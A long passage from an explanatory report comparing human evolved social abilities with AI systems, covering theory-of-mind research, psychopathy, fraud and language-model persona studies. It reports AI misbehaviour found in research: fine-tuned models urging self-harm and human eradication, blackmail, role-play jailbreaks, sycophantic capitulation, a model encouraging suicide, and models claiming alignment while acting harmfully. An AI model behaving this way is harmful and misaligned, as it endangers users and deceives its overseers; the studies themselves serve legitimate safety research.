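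Both sides can accept the laboratory result, because most of those studies showed participants a stranger they couldn't question, investigate or punish, which left them with only the weakest part of their defences. This matters when testing the prediction that AI systems will defend themselves poorly against exploiters, because people would also be at a disadvantage in a test where an anonymous stranger lies once by text.

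### How to tell whether a trait is an adaptation

A trait can be useful and widespread without being an adaptation, meaning a trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised this objection in 1979, complaining that biologists took traits one at a time, invented a plausible history for each, and replaced it with another when it failed. A trait can also be a by-product of something else that selection favoured, or come from learning or culture. Reading, for example, is complex, useful and common, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a mechanism for reading.

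Evolutionary psychologists defend their hypotheses by arguing that they predict details nobody had reason to expect. For example, people are less angry when an offender gains more from the offence, although a common theory of fairness predicts the reverse. This finding supports the claim that anger responds to how much weight others give one's welfare, but it doesn't show how people came to have this mechanism. A child who learns from repeated quarrels which offences predict further bad treatment could develop the same pattern of anger.

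Evidence from many societies has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues found the correlation in all 61 societies they studied, so the customs of a few countries cannot explain it. But children everywhere grow up with friends, rivals and people who break promises, and similar experience could teach them similar lessons. Researchers need other evidence to separate the two explanations, such as studies of infants or other primates, and they still disagree about how much of human social skill is innate rather than learned.

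Whether people's way of weighing others' interests comes from genes or experience matters more for AI systems than for most of psychology. If only selection on genes can produce a stable way of doing this, then the premise that nothing in AI training replaces that selection looks strong. But if people learn much of it by dealing repeatedly with others who remember, retaliate and forgive, then an AI system could in principle learn it too, provided that its training included such dealings or an adequate record of them.

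## How much of human social skill is inherited, and how robust is it?

A child has to learn social rules, including when to apologise, how blunt she can be with an aunt, and what a promise commits her to. Researchers disagree about how much we inherit the underlying abilities, such as copying other people and working out what they believe.

Nativists hold that genes supply a specialised mechanism for thinking about minds. Tomasello, the psychologist who suggests that engineers could learn from how biological agents evolved, instead emphasises an evolved motive to share goals. Two people carrying a table, for example, treat the task as something they are doing together, and he thinks much of human thought grew out of such joint activity. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks genes play a much smaller part.

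### Instincts or gadgets

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, a summary of her 2018 book, Heyes argues that imitation, language and theory of mind are "cognitive gadgets", mental mechanisms that children build from general learning abilities and what they learn from other people. She compares them to reading, which also relies on specialised brain processes.

Heyes does allow for a genetic "starter kit". She thinks genetic evolution made humans more tolerant of one another than their primate ancestors, keener on social rewards, faster at forming associations and better at controlling impulses. It also directed babies' attention towards people. Newborns follow a face-like triangle of dark blobs for longer than they follow the same triangle upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds of similar pitch.

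Heyes's account of imitation shows how learning could produce the social skills that aren't inherited. A baby can see her mother smile but can't see her own face, so it isn't obvious how she knows which muscles to move. Reports from the late 1970s that newborns copy facial expressions suggested that babies are born able to match what they see to their own movements. Heyes proposes that they learn the match by association. Adults repeatedly copy a baby's expressions, so she often sees a smile while she is smiling, and eventually the sight alone can prompt the movement. A large study of newborns in 2016 tested eleven gestures and found no imitation of any of them. Adults can also learn new matches. They don't usually imitate robots, but after brief training in which they make the same movements as a robot, they imitate robots as much as they imitate people.

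Heyes cites a study of theory of mind in five-year-old twins. Identical twins were no more alike in this ability than fraternal twins, which suggests that genes do little to explain why one child is better at it than another. But twin studies detect only the effects of genes that differ between people. Genes give nearly everyone two arms, for example, but a twin study of the number of arms would find little genetic influence.

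*Cognitive gadgets: A provocative but flawed manifesto* (2019), a reply to Heyes's book, disputes her use of twin studies and accuses her of cherry-picking evidence. In his review of the book, Morin notes that researchers now take seriously the idea that specialised mental processes can arise through learning, but he finds her view of explicit cultural training "rather extreme".

### Toddlers and apes

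The best-known evidence for an inherited difference is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), from Tomasello's group in Leipzig. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. In tests about space, quantity and cause, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right and orangutans 59%. In the social tests, children got 74% right, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of test.

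One task accounts for much of the gap between children's and chimpanzees' social scores. Participants watched someone solve a simple problem whose solution wasn't obvious, then tried it themselves. Children succeeded 86% of the time and chimpanzees 10%. This task makes up a third of the social score, and without it the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20.

The children had also been using language for about a year. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, but that is not the same as a human upbringing. A child who inherited only a strong interest in people might reach the same scores by learning from them. The tests may also miss real differences between species, because the 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) scored much as the apes had.

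According to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. People bred dogs to live among people, and this selection seems to have made them more attuned to humans without making them cleverer in general.

None of these tests measures the motive Tomasello proposes. In 2006 he, Felix Warneken and Frances Chen had an adult play cooperative games with toddlers and with three young chimpanzees. When the adult stopped partway through, the toddlers tried to get the adult to rejoin, but the chimpanzees didn't. Three chimpanzees are very few, but the result fits the idea that children value doing the task together as well as its outcome.

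### Babies and false beliefs

Nativists base much of their argument on studies of babies, who have had little time to learn. Most of the experiments concern false belief. In the café case, the woman may think she can still cancel the lease, while her friend knows the deadline has passed. To understand why she is so calm, he has to keep track of a belief he knows is wrong.

In the standard test for children, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look. Younger children tend to name the box, where the marble is. In *False-belief understanding in infants*, Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) report that children begin to answer such direct questions correctly at about four, but argue that babies show the same understanding in their second year when tested without questions.

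That claim goes back to a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon. An adult hid a toy, and the toy then moved without her seeing it. Babies of 15 months looked longer when she reached where it now was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Leslie (2005), in *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, wrote that the finding, if correct, strongly supported a specialised mechanism that matures in the second year.

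The finding is now much less secure. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues acknowledge in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that more than 30 papers report positive results in children aged six months to three years. But Baillargeon and her former students produced 11 of the 15 papers that used her looking-time method, and independent attempts to repeat the results have mostly failed. One experiment found the original pattern even with a toy crane in place of the adult. Adults didn't think the crane had beliefs, so the babies may have been responding to something simpler. Heyes had already proposed in *False belief in infancy* that babies in such experiments look longer at scenes whose colours, shapes and movements are newer to them.

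Eye-tracking studies have fared no better. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that most of 20 two-year-olds looked first towards the place where an actor with a false belief should reach. Southgate and Csibra later joined Kampis, Kármán and colleagues for *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), which tested 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest, of whom 90 paid enough attention to be included. Only 49 of the 90 correctly anticipated the actor's reach in a practice trial, when her belief was true. In the false-belief trial, 22 of those 49 looked to the correct side first, which is no better than chance. If the procedure doesn't reliably get toddlers to predict an action, it can't show whether they understand beliefs.

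In a larger collaboration, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) used an easier test. Their paper, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, examined whether people's eye movements differ depending on whether the person they are watching knows where an object is. They did in 703 adults but not in 521 toddlers. The toddlers may have lacked the ability to tell the difference, or had it without showing it in their gaze. For now, the baby studies neither establish nor rule out an inborn grasp of belief.

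### Growing up without words for beliefs

If children learn about beliefs through conversation, people who miss that conversation should have trouble understanding beliefs. Deaf people in Nicaragua provide a natural experiment. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, deaf pupils at a school in Managua began to create a sign language. It had very few signs for mental states at first, but more by the time younger children learned it.

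In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that the older of these signers were less likely than the younger ones to pass a false-belief test, although they had about ten more years of experience watching people. Signers whose language developed during the two-year study also improved on the test. Heyes takes this as evidence that children learn to read minds largely from people who can already do it.

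Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults with even less access to language. They had never learned a sign language and communicated with their hearing families through gestures they had invented. All four could say what a person across the table saw, and they did as well as the comparison groups at judging how an object looked from the other side. They did worse on false belief than six of the older signers and a group of hearing adults with little or no schooling, so a lack of schooling alone can't explain the difference. However, some people in the comparison groups also failed, and a sample of four is very small.

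These four adults nevertheless showed no sign of social impairment and interacted easily with familiar and unfamiliar people. A person can evidently manage much of social life without passing a false-belief test.

Language may not be the whole explanation. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children with delayed language are late to understand false beliefs even when the test uses as few words as possible. But in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024) found that children with cochlear implants passed when the story was told in words and did no better than chance in two tests without words. If language simply gave them the concept of a false belief, they should have been able to use it in all three tests.

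### What the argument needs

The evidence for learning is strongest for concepts of belief, norms and manners. Even the rules for choosing whom to learn from differ between cultures. Heyes cites a finding that Fijians are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. Fairness towards strangers also varies. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported experiments in 15 populations in which people from communities with more market trade gave larger shares of money to anonymous partners.

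People probably inherit an interest in faces and voices, pleasure in getting a response, tolerance of company, and a long childhood in which to learn. Heyes accepts most of this. She also stresses that parents, other adults and friends spend years repeating the same stories to a child and correcting the same mistakes.

This division affects the versions of the missing-evolution argument differently. The incomprehension version, on which AI systems can't understand social situations, loses much of its support if people acquire concepts of belief mainly through language, because language models have plenty of language to learn from. The missing-motive version loses much less, since even on Heyes's account, a child learns manners partly because her genes make other people's responses rewarding. The fragility version depends on whether those inherited rewards keep her behaviour steady in new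 situations. An interest in other people's reactions could do this by helping her notice that she has hurt someone, even when no rule covers the case.

### Understanding without concern

Psychopathy is a naturally occurring example of social understanding without much concern for others. It is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness. Researchers usually measure it in prisons with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which gives a score out of 40 based on an interview and official records.

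Lindsey Drayton and colleagues tested prisoners with a task in which a cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls, some of which may be behind it. People are usually slower to say how many dots they can see themselves if the figure sees a different number, which suggests that its viewpoint intrudes on their own. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores were slowed less, but could report what the figure saw when asked. *Visual perspective taking neural processing in forensic cases with high density EEG* describes the result as an ability to take another's perspective when it serves a goal and to ignore it otherwise. But Heyes and others have found that arrows can slow people down in the same way, so the task may measure what catches attention rather than what people assume about minds.

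Other evidence also separates understanding from concern. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes a study of 110 adults in which those with more psychopathic traits responded less to other people's emotions but were no worse at taking their perspective. Autistic traits showed the opposite pattern.

In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 121 imprisoned men, 37 with high psychopathy scores, 44 with intermediate scores and 40 with low ones. The men saw pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. Men with high scores had a typical response in brain areas involved in pain and empathy when they imagined their own injury, but an unusual one when they imagined another person's. Brain activity is only an indirect measure of concern, and all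 the men were prisoners, so the study is weak evidence about people with similar traits who stay out of prison.

These studies support one part of the missing-motive version, that an agent can know what someone feels without being moved by it. The comparison with AI doesn't go much further. Men with psychopathy still want money, status and excitement, while a language model that lacks human concern need not have any of those desires. The checklist also includes impulsiveness and criminal history as well as coldness. And a language model has no pain of its own to use as a guide to someone else's.

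Psychopathy is also a problem for the argument's account of people, because those who have it descend from the same cooperative ancestors as everyone else. The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that natural selection might maintain a small number of cheats, who do well as long as most people are trustworthy. If she was right, living in groups produced some of the people who exploit others as well as the defences against them.

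### How people fail

Consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, and many victims tell nobody. This total doesn't show that people in general are easy to fool, because a swindler who can contact millions of people needs very few of them to pay. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in 2012 that this is why some email swindlers tell absurd stories. An implausible message puts off everyone who would have become suspicious later, so the swindler spends time only on the most promising targets.

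Social pressure affects a much larger share of people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another in length. People working alone almost never got it wrong. When everyone else in the room, all of them working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer aloud, participants agreed with them about 37% of the time. About a quarter of participants never gave in. A single ally who answered correctly cut errors by roughly three quarters. In 2023, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with Swiss students and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when the researchers paid students for correct answers.

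These participants could see the right answer, so the language models in *FlipFlop* are not alone in giving in to pressure. Conformity isn't always a mistake either, since several people who agree are often right. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* discusses the proposal that humans evolved a bias towards conformity because it helps them learn useful information, but cautions that most of the research behind such proposals doesn't test directly for an adaptation.

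Some failures may come from evolutionary mismatch, in which a tendency that worked in small groups misfires in new conditions. Months of daily attention used to be good evidence of affection because nobody could give it to many people at once, but an online romance scammer can send loving messages to dozens. Moral outrage may misfire similarly, since denouncing someone online carries little risk and can win the approval of thousands of strangers.

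In 2021, William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that people who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. Karpathy says something similar about models and upvotes, but here the users themselves drift towards whatever wins approval. The study can't show how outrage worked in ancestral groups, and learning explains the change without reference to them. Heyes rejects the idea that people have "Stone Age minds" and thinks new technologies will drive further cultural evolution of the mind. She also thinks this flexibility makes human minds more fragile, because a war or an epidemic could destroy the means of passing on a skill as well as the skill itself.

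### Where people hold up

People's social skills are most robust when they deal repeatedly with others they know and can ask questions, consult a third person and walk away. The friend in the café has most of these advantages. He can phone the landlord or ask the woman's sister what she has already signed, and he will still know the woman next year. Swindlers try to remove these advantages by insisting on secrecy and an immediate answer. The checks that make up epistemic vigilance do little good if the victim has no time to apply them.

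People can also be honest without a continuing relationship. Alain Cohn and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, theatres and other places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held the equivalent of about 13 dollars. On average, people were more honest when the temptation was larger, though return rates differed widely between countries. The staff were at work and had met the person who handed in the wallet, so they weren't fully anonymous. Even so, most of them didn't contact the owner when the wallet held no money, although the missing-evolution argument expects people to show this kind of restraint.

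Institutions provide much of the protection people have when dealing with strangers. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, a cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel, and a court can make a dishonest seller repay. These arrangements are too recent to be products of natural selection on genes, and they work for people whose own judgement has already failed.

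## Can learning from human text stand in for an evolutionary history?

A baby is born with an interest in people and then spends years among relatives who correct her. A language model has neither advantage, but it is pretrained on an enormous amount of text by people who had both. Whether this text can stand in for an evolutionary history depends on how training differs from natural selection and on what a model acquires when it learns to predict people.

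### What each process changes and keeps

The variation that natural selection acts on comes from each child's new mix of its parents' genes, plus a few random copying errors. Selection then depends on how many children a person raises over a whole life. A woman may raise fewer children because she trusted a swindler, had bad teeth or lived through several dry summers, and the number of children doesn't show which was responsible. The next generation inherits the genes of people who reproduced, but what the woman learned about swindlers is passed on only if she told someone.

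Gradient descent adjusts a single model based on its errors, whereas natural selection filters a population by how many offspring its members leave. Every word in a batch of text contributes to the model's error, so the signal is far more detailed than a count of offspring. What the model learns from one batch carries over to the next, although later batches can overwrite some of it.

The two processes also differ in how much information they can accumulate. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, estimate that selection on our ancestors gained only a few bits per generation. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a couple has four children and two of them live to reproduce, selection has picked half of them, which supplies log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. The physicist David MacKay showed in a simple model that sexual reproduction can speed this up greatly, because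 it combines good mutations from different families. But the accumulated information still has to fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion positions. Each holds one of four chemical letters, worth 2 bits, so the genome can store at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

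### Would a small genome favour real friendship?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the small size of the human genome helps explain why some people are honest even when they would gain by lying. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. Genes could have encoded instructions for pretending, covering whom to deceive, what they are likely to check, and when the truth would come out. But those instructions would take up many genes, and our ancestors had to appear honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Genes that make people care about their friends produce much the same appearance with far less detail. Gradient descent isn't limited in this way. It can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so a model can learn what a friend would say in each kind of conversation without acquiring anything that resembles friendship.

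This is a plausible account of human honesty, but a small genome doesn't make friendship likely on its own. Lions have a genome of similar size, and males routinely kill other males' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite lions as evidence that most evolved animals are unlike humans in this respect. A small genome can only have helped in combination with something else, perhaps partners who remembered a betrayal and could help someone else instead.

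The genome and a model's parameters also do different jobs, so comparing their sizes is less informative than it seems. A genome is a recipe for a brain that goes on to learn, and an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. That is enough to store detailed knowledge of how to lie, which many adults have. The friend in the café knows which lies he would get away with and may still want to tell the truth. If the adult brain is the right comparison for a trained model, both have ample storage, and the important difference is what drove their learning. A child learns partly from the pleasure of being liked, while a model in pretraining learns from its errors in predicting text.

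A model also can't store every conversation in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four bytes each, that comes to 60 terabytes, over 70 times the size of the model, so training has to favour patterns that cover many cases. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions. But a general pattern isn't necessarily a kind one, because the ability to imitate any character, kind or cruel, is also general. More storage removes one reason to expect real friendliness in a model, but it doesn't rule friendliness out.

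### What human text contains

The opposing argument is that human text can stand in for an evolutionary history because evolved people wrote it. Consider a novel in which a father gives his daughter a kidney and refuses his cousin a loan. To predict what he will do for the next relative who asks, a model needs something like a welfare trade-off ratio, even if the term never appears in the novel. Letters, advice columns, court records and family quarrels supply millions of such cases, along with what people said afterwards. Even if natural selection produced the father's priorities, a model could learn them from text without going through selection itself.

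Culture strengthens the case that learning from human text can stand in for an evolutionary history. Organised opposition to slavery is only a few centuries old, so new genes can't explain it. Opponents of slavery made their arguments in sermons, pamphlets and speeches, and those arguments are in the training data.

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, treats this dependence on people as the main fact about current AI. In a 2026 talk, described by the John Templeton Foundation, she compared language models to the soup in a folk tale. Travellers promise villagers soup made from stones, and it turns out rich because the villagers add carrots, onions and chicken. For a language model, the ingredients are the writing of millions of people and the work of those who label data, refine prompts and rate answers. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026)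 sets the same tale beside one about a digital child and one about the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues conclude in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people should regard large models primarily as a way of using information that others have accumulated, like print or internet search, and not as intelligent agents.

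Gopnik's account explains how a model could give good advice about the café without a history of its own, just as a library can hold good advice. It is less useful for predicting whether the advice will stay good. A model composes a new answer each time, so a user's pleading can change its advice in a way that a reader's pleading can't change a book. A company can also let a model negotiate or spend money. Gopnik said she would revise her view for a system that could explore the outside world by itself and change what it thought as a result, as a two-year-old does.

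Sornette, Lera and Wu argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models absorb the whole record of human dealings, including coercion. On their view, blackmail is the extreme end of a range that also includes market prices, authority and ultimatums, so a model that resorts to blackmail is generalising from things people do when power is very unequal. Their argument is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that training on more human text makes a model more decent. A child meets bad examples too, but she usually wants to please some people more than others, which gives her a reason to copy those people. Pretraining gives a model no such reason, because it rewards predicting a swindler's words as much as a friend's.

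### Predicting a motive and having one

The missing-motive version already contains the reply that a system can predict kindness without being kind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to something shut in a box that has to predict a conversation between two aliens, with trillions of examples to learn from. It might become very good at this without sharing any of the aliens' feelings.

Whether the difference matters depends on what a motive is. If a motive requires feeling, no behavioural test can show whether a model has one. A more practical definition is that an agent has a motive to protect someone if it finds another way to protect her when the usual way fails, and gives up other things to do so. Experimenters can test for both. In most written conversations, people reassure someone who is frightened. Suppose that reassurance would lead the woman in the café to miss the last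 day for cancelling her lease. A model that only repeats what people usually write would still reassure her, while a model with a motive to protect her would tell her about the deadline.

A good enough predictor would also pass this test, because it would predict that a real friend mentions the deadline. It would act like a good friend for as long as it kept predicting one. It should differ from a system with its own motive when something in the conversation makes another character more likely. A request to play somebody else, for example, should change the prediction but not the motive.

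Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide evidence of this kind for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers asked harmful questions directly, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When a prompt first told them to play someone likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. These models' restraint largely depended on the role they were playing. But the prompts came from a collection meant to defeat safeguards, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. People in roles such as debt collector or prison guard also do things they would refuse to do as private individuals.

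Asking a model about its motives won't settle this question. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on harmful material from six narrow fields, such as risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves that way, but others behaved harmfully while still claiming to be aligned, that is, to act as people intended.

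### What post-training selects

After pretraining, a model can continue the words of an honest adviser or a swindler. Post-training makes some continuations more likely than others, which in effect picks one character from the many in the training text.

Lu and colleagues investigated where that character comes from. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts per role. While a model writes, it computes internal numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for each role and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. The main direction had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, with the models' ordinary assistant character close to the consultants' end. The researchers then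 defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activations for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles.

Moving a model's activations along the axis changes what it writes even without post-training. Lu and colleagues did this with the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often people with a religious purpose. This is good evidence that human text supplies much of a model's helpful character, and that post-training adds details such as being an AI.

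Post-training also differs from natural selection in that it favours answers that score well, usually soon after the model gives them. A person who rates advice about the café can't see whether the café closed a year later, whereas our ancestors and their children lived with the consequences of bad advice. Companies do collect later signals, such as whether users come back, which is part of what Karpathy calls commercial evolution. But this signal can favour bad advice, because users who enjoy it may well come back.

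### Competition or domestication?

Some researchers find AI's lack of an evolutionary history reassuring. AI pioneer Yann LeCun argues that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks they are going through it now, because competing companies and armed forces adopt whichever systems work best and drop the rest. He expects the systems that survive to deceive people, seek power and observe only weak moral limits, because those traits help them compete.

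In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarises a reply he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection: models vary, new versions inherit from old ones, and some do better than others because of their traits. But these conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, and breeders who rejected aggressive animals produced mostly gentle ones. Boudry counts an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, current AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release, and they usually want friendly ones.

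Boudry adds that fierce competition between companies needn't make their products aggressive. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become safer because passengers want safety. The comparison works less well for an AI agent that acts for its owner against other people, because passengers want safety for themselves, while the buyer of a bargaining agent isn't the person it misleads. Boudry notes that breeders selected some dogs for aggression towards other animals but not towards their guardians, and buyers of AI might want something similar. Domestication therefore gives a reason to expect obedience to owners and customers, which may include flattery, but much less reason to expect fairness to strangers.

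The disagreement is partly about timing. Hendrycks describes a future in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, and Boudry agrees that AI systems could become dangerous if people let them compete and reproduce without control. Domestication is the better comparison for today's models, since developers still choose which behaviour to reward and which models to release.

### Narrow training, broad effects

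If post-training picks a character, a little more training might pick a different one. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In these 6,000 examples, the assistant responded to programming tasks with code that had security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. In response to unrelated prompts, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

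*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the security holes alone can't explain the change. The model may have learned from what the code implied about someone who would hide its flaws. Researchers still disagree, and some instead emphasise a harmful persona already in the model or properties of the training process.

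Later experiments produced the effect in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35.00% in four models after fine-tuning on three sets of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on well-behaved examples rarely caused misalignment. The harmful training strengthened internal features that respond to manipulation, mockery, role-play and requests to bypass a model's restrictions.

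*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports tests of whether such features cause the misbehaviour. When researchers removed a direction associated with a harmful persona throughout a limited form of fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding task. Removing a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. But in another experiment, pushing a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. The persona seems to play some part in misalignment, but researchers can't yet use it to prevent the problem reliably.

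Retraining can partly reverse misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code and was then retrained on correct data. The retraining reduced activity in the internal features most responsible for the misalignment. But when the correct data was about health instead of code, a feature the researchers call the "toxic persona" stayed above its original level.

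The exact rates of misbehaviour are unreliable. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies use about fifty questions at most, and that the results change with the questions, the AI judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. They used 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour to test eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no effect. They trained each model only once per dataset, so some differences could be due to chance.

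The spread of misbehaviour counts against the idea that a model stores its social behaviour as many separate patterns. If it did, training the model on insecure code should not affect its advice about money. Good conduct in different areas seems to depend partly on something shared, as it does in a person of settled character. But this shared basis is easier to change in a model, since 6,000 examples were enough to change it, a tiny amount next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

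The missing-evolution argument predicts fragility in an adviser who stays the same while the situation changes. Fine-tuning changes the adviser, so this finding doesn't quite match that prediction. The closest human equivalent might be a first job at a firm that cheats its customers, but these studies include no such comparison. The finding still matters in practice because businesses fine-tune models for their own purposes.

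### Drift in long conversations

A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so it is a fairer test of whether the model keeps its character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspected that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer.

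Lu and colleagues tested their three models with users simulated by other AI systems, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer (R² of 0.10). The models seem to have responded mostly to the latest message, and less to the length of the conversation.

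Moving away from the assistant character carries some risk. Lu and colleagues asked models to play various roles and then put harmful questions to them. The further a model's first answer was from the assistant character, the more often it went on to answer harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, though the two are about equally far from the assistant. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, when a friend's concern would matter most, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from the assistant character until it encouraged thoughts of suicide.

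The researchers reduced harmful answers by setting a minimum position on the axis. At several layers of the model, they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point along it, and τ is the minimum. Suppose that v has length 1 and the minimum is 5. If the model is at 2, the formula adds 3v and brings it up to 5. If it is at 6, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

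In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in 57 long sessions of real work with coding agents. They copied a session at various points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. An AI judge scored how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. In tests based on one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real work than after the filler. The shift appeared early and didn't grow steadily. Newer models don't all drift less. Among those the researchers added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly shifted.

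These scores measure a model's manner, such as whether it claims to like Python, more than conduct that could let someone down. The measured shift also depends on the judge. The main judge found an average shift of 0.165 across all 57 sessions, but other AI judges disagreed even about its direction. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models that Ding and colleagues tested, although their control experiments suggest that it works as a general reset rather than a specific correction for drift.

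Neither study put people through the same conversations, so neither can show that models drift more than people would. People also talk differently after working with a colleague for hours, and listening to someone in despair affects many of them, which is one reason therapists have supervisors.

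## How well do AI systems understand people and social situations?

A language model can keep a steady manner and still misread the person it is talking to. If the incomprehension version of the missing-evolution argument is right, this should happen all the time. The first of the five predictions is that it happens only after a small change to a familiar case. Psychologists' tests of theory of mind can help check both, since a researcher can change a few words of a story and compare the model's answers.

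### A bag of popcorn

One test for children uses a container with something unexpected inside. In a version for language models, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see what is in it, but she reads the label. To answer correctly that she believes it holds chocolate, a reader has to keep her belief separate from what the bag actually holds. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, gave the answer "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

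In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to her believing it contained chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read (98%), when a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label (97%), and when she had filled and labelled the bag herself (87%). The model favoured popcorn when asked what Sam loves eating, given that she was delighted to find the transparent bag, but it switched to chocolate when the prompt contained an accidental double space.

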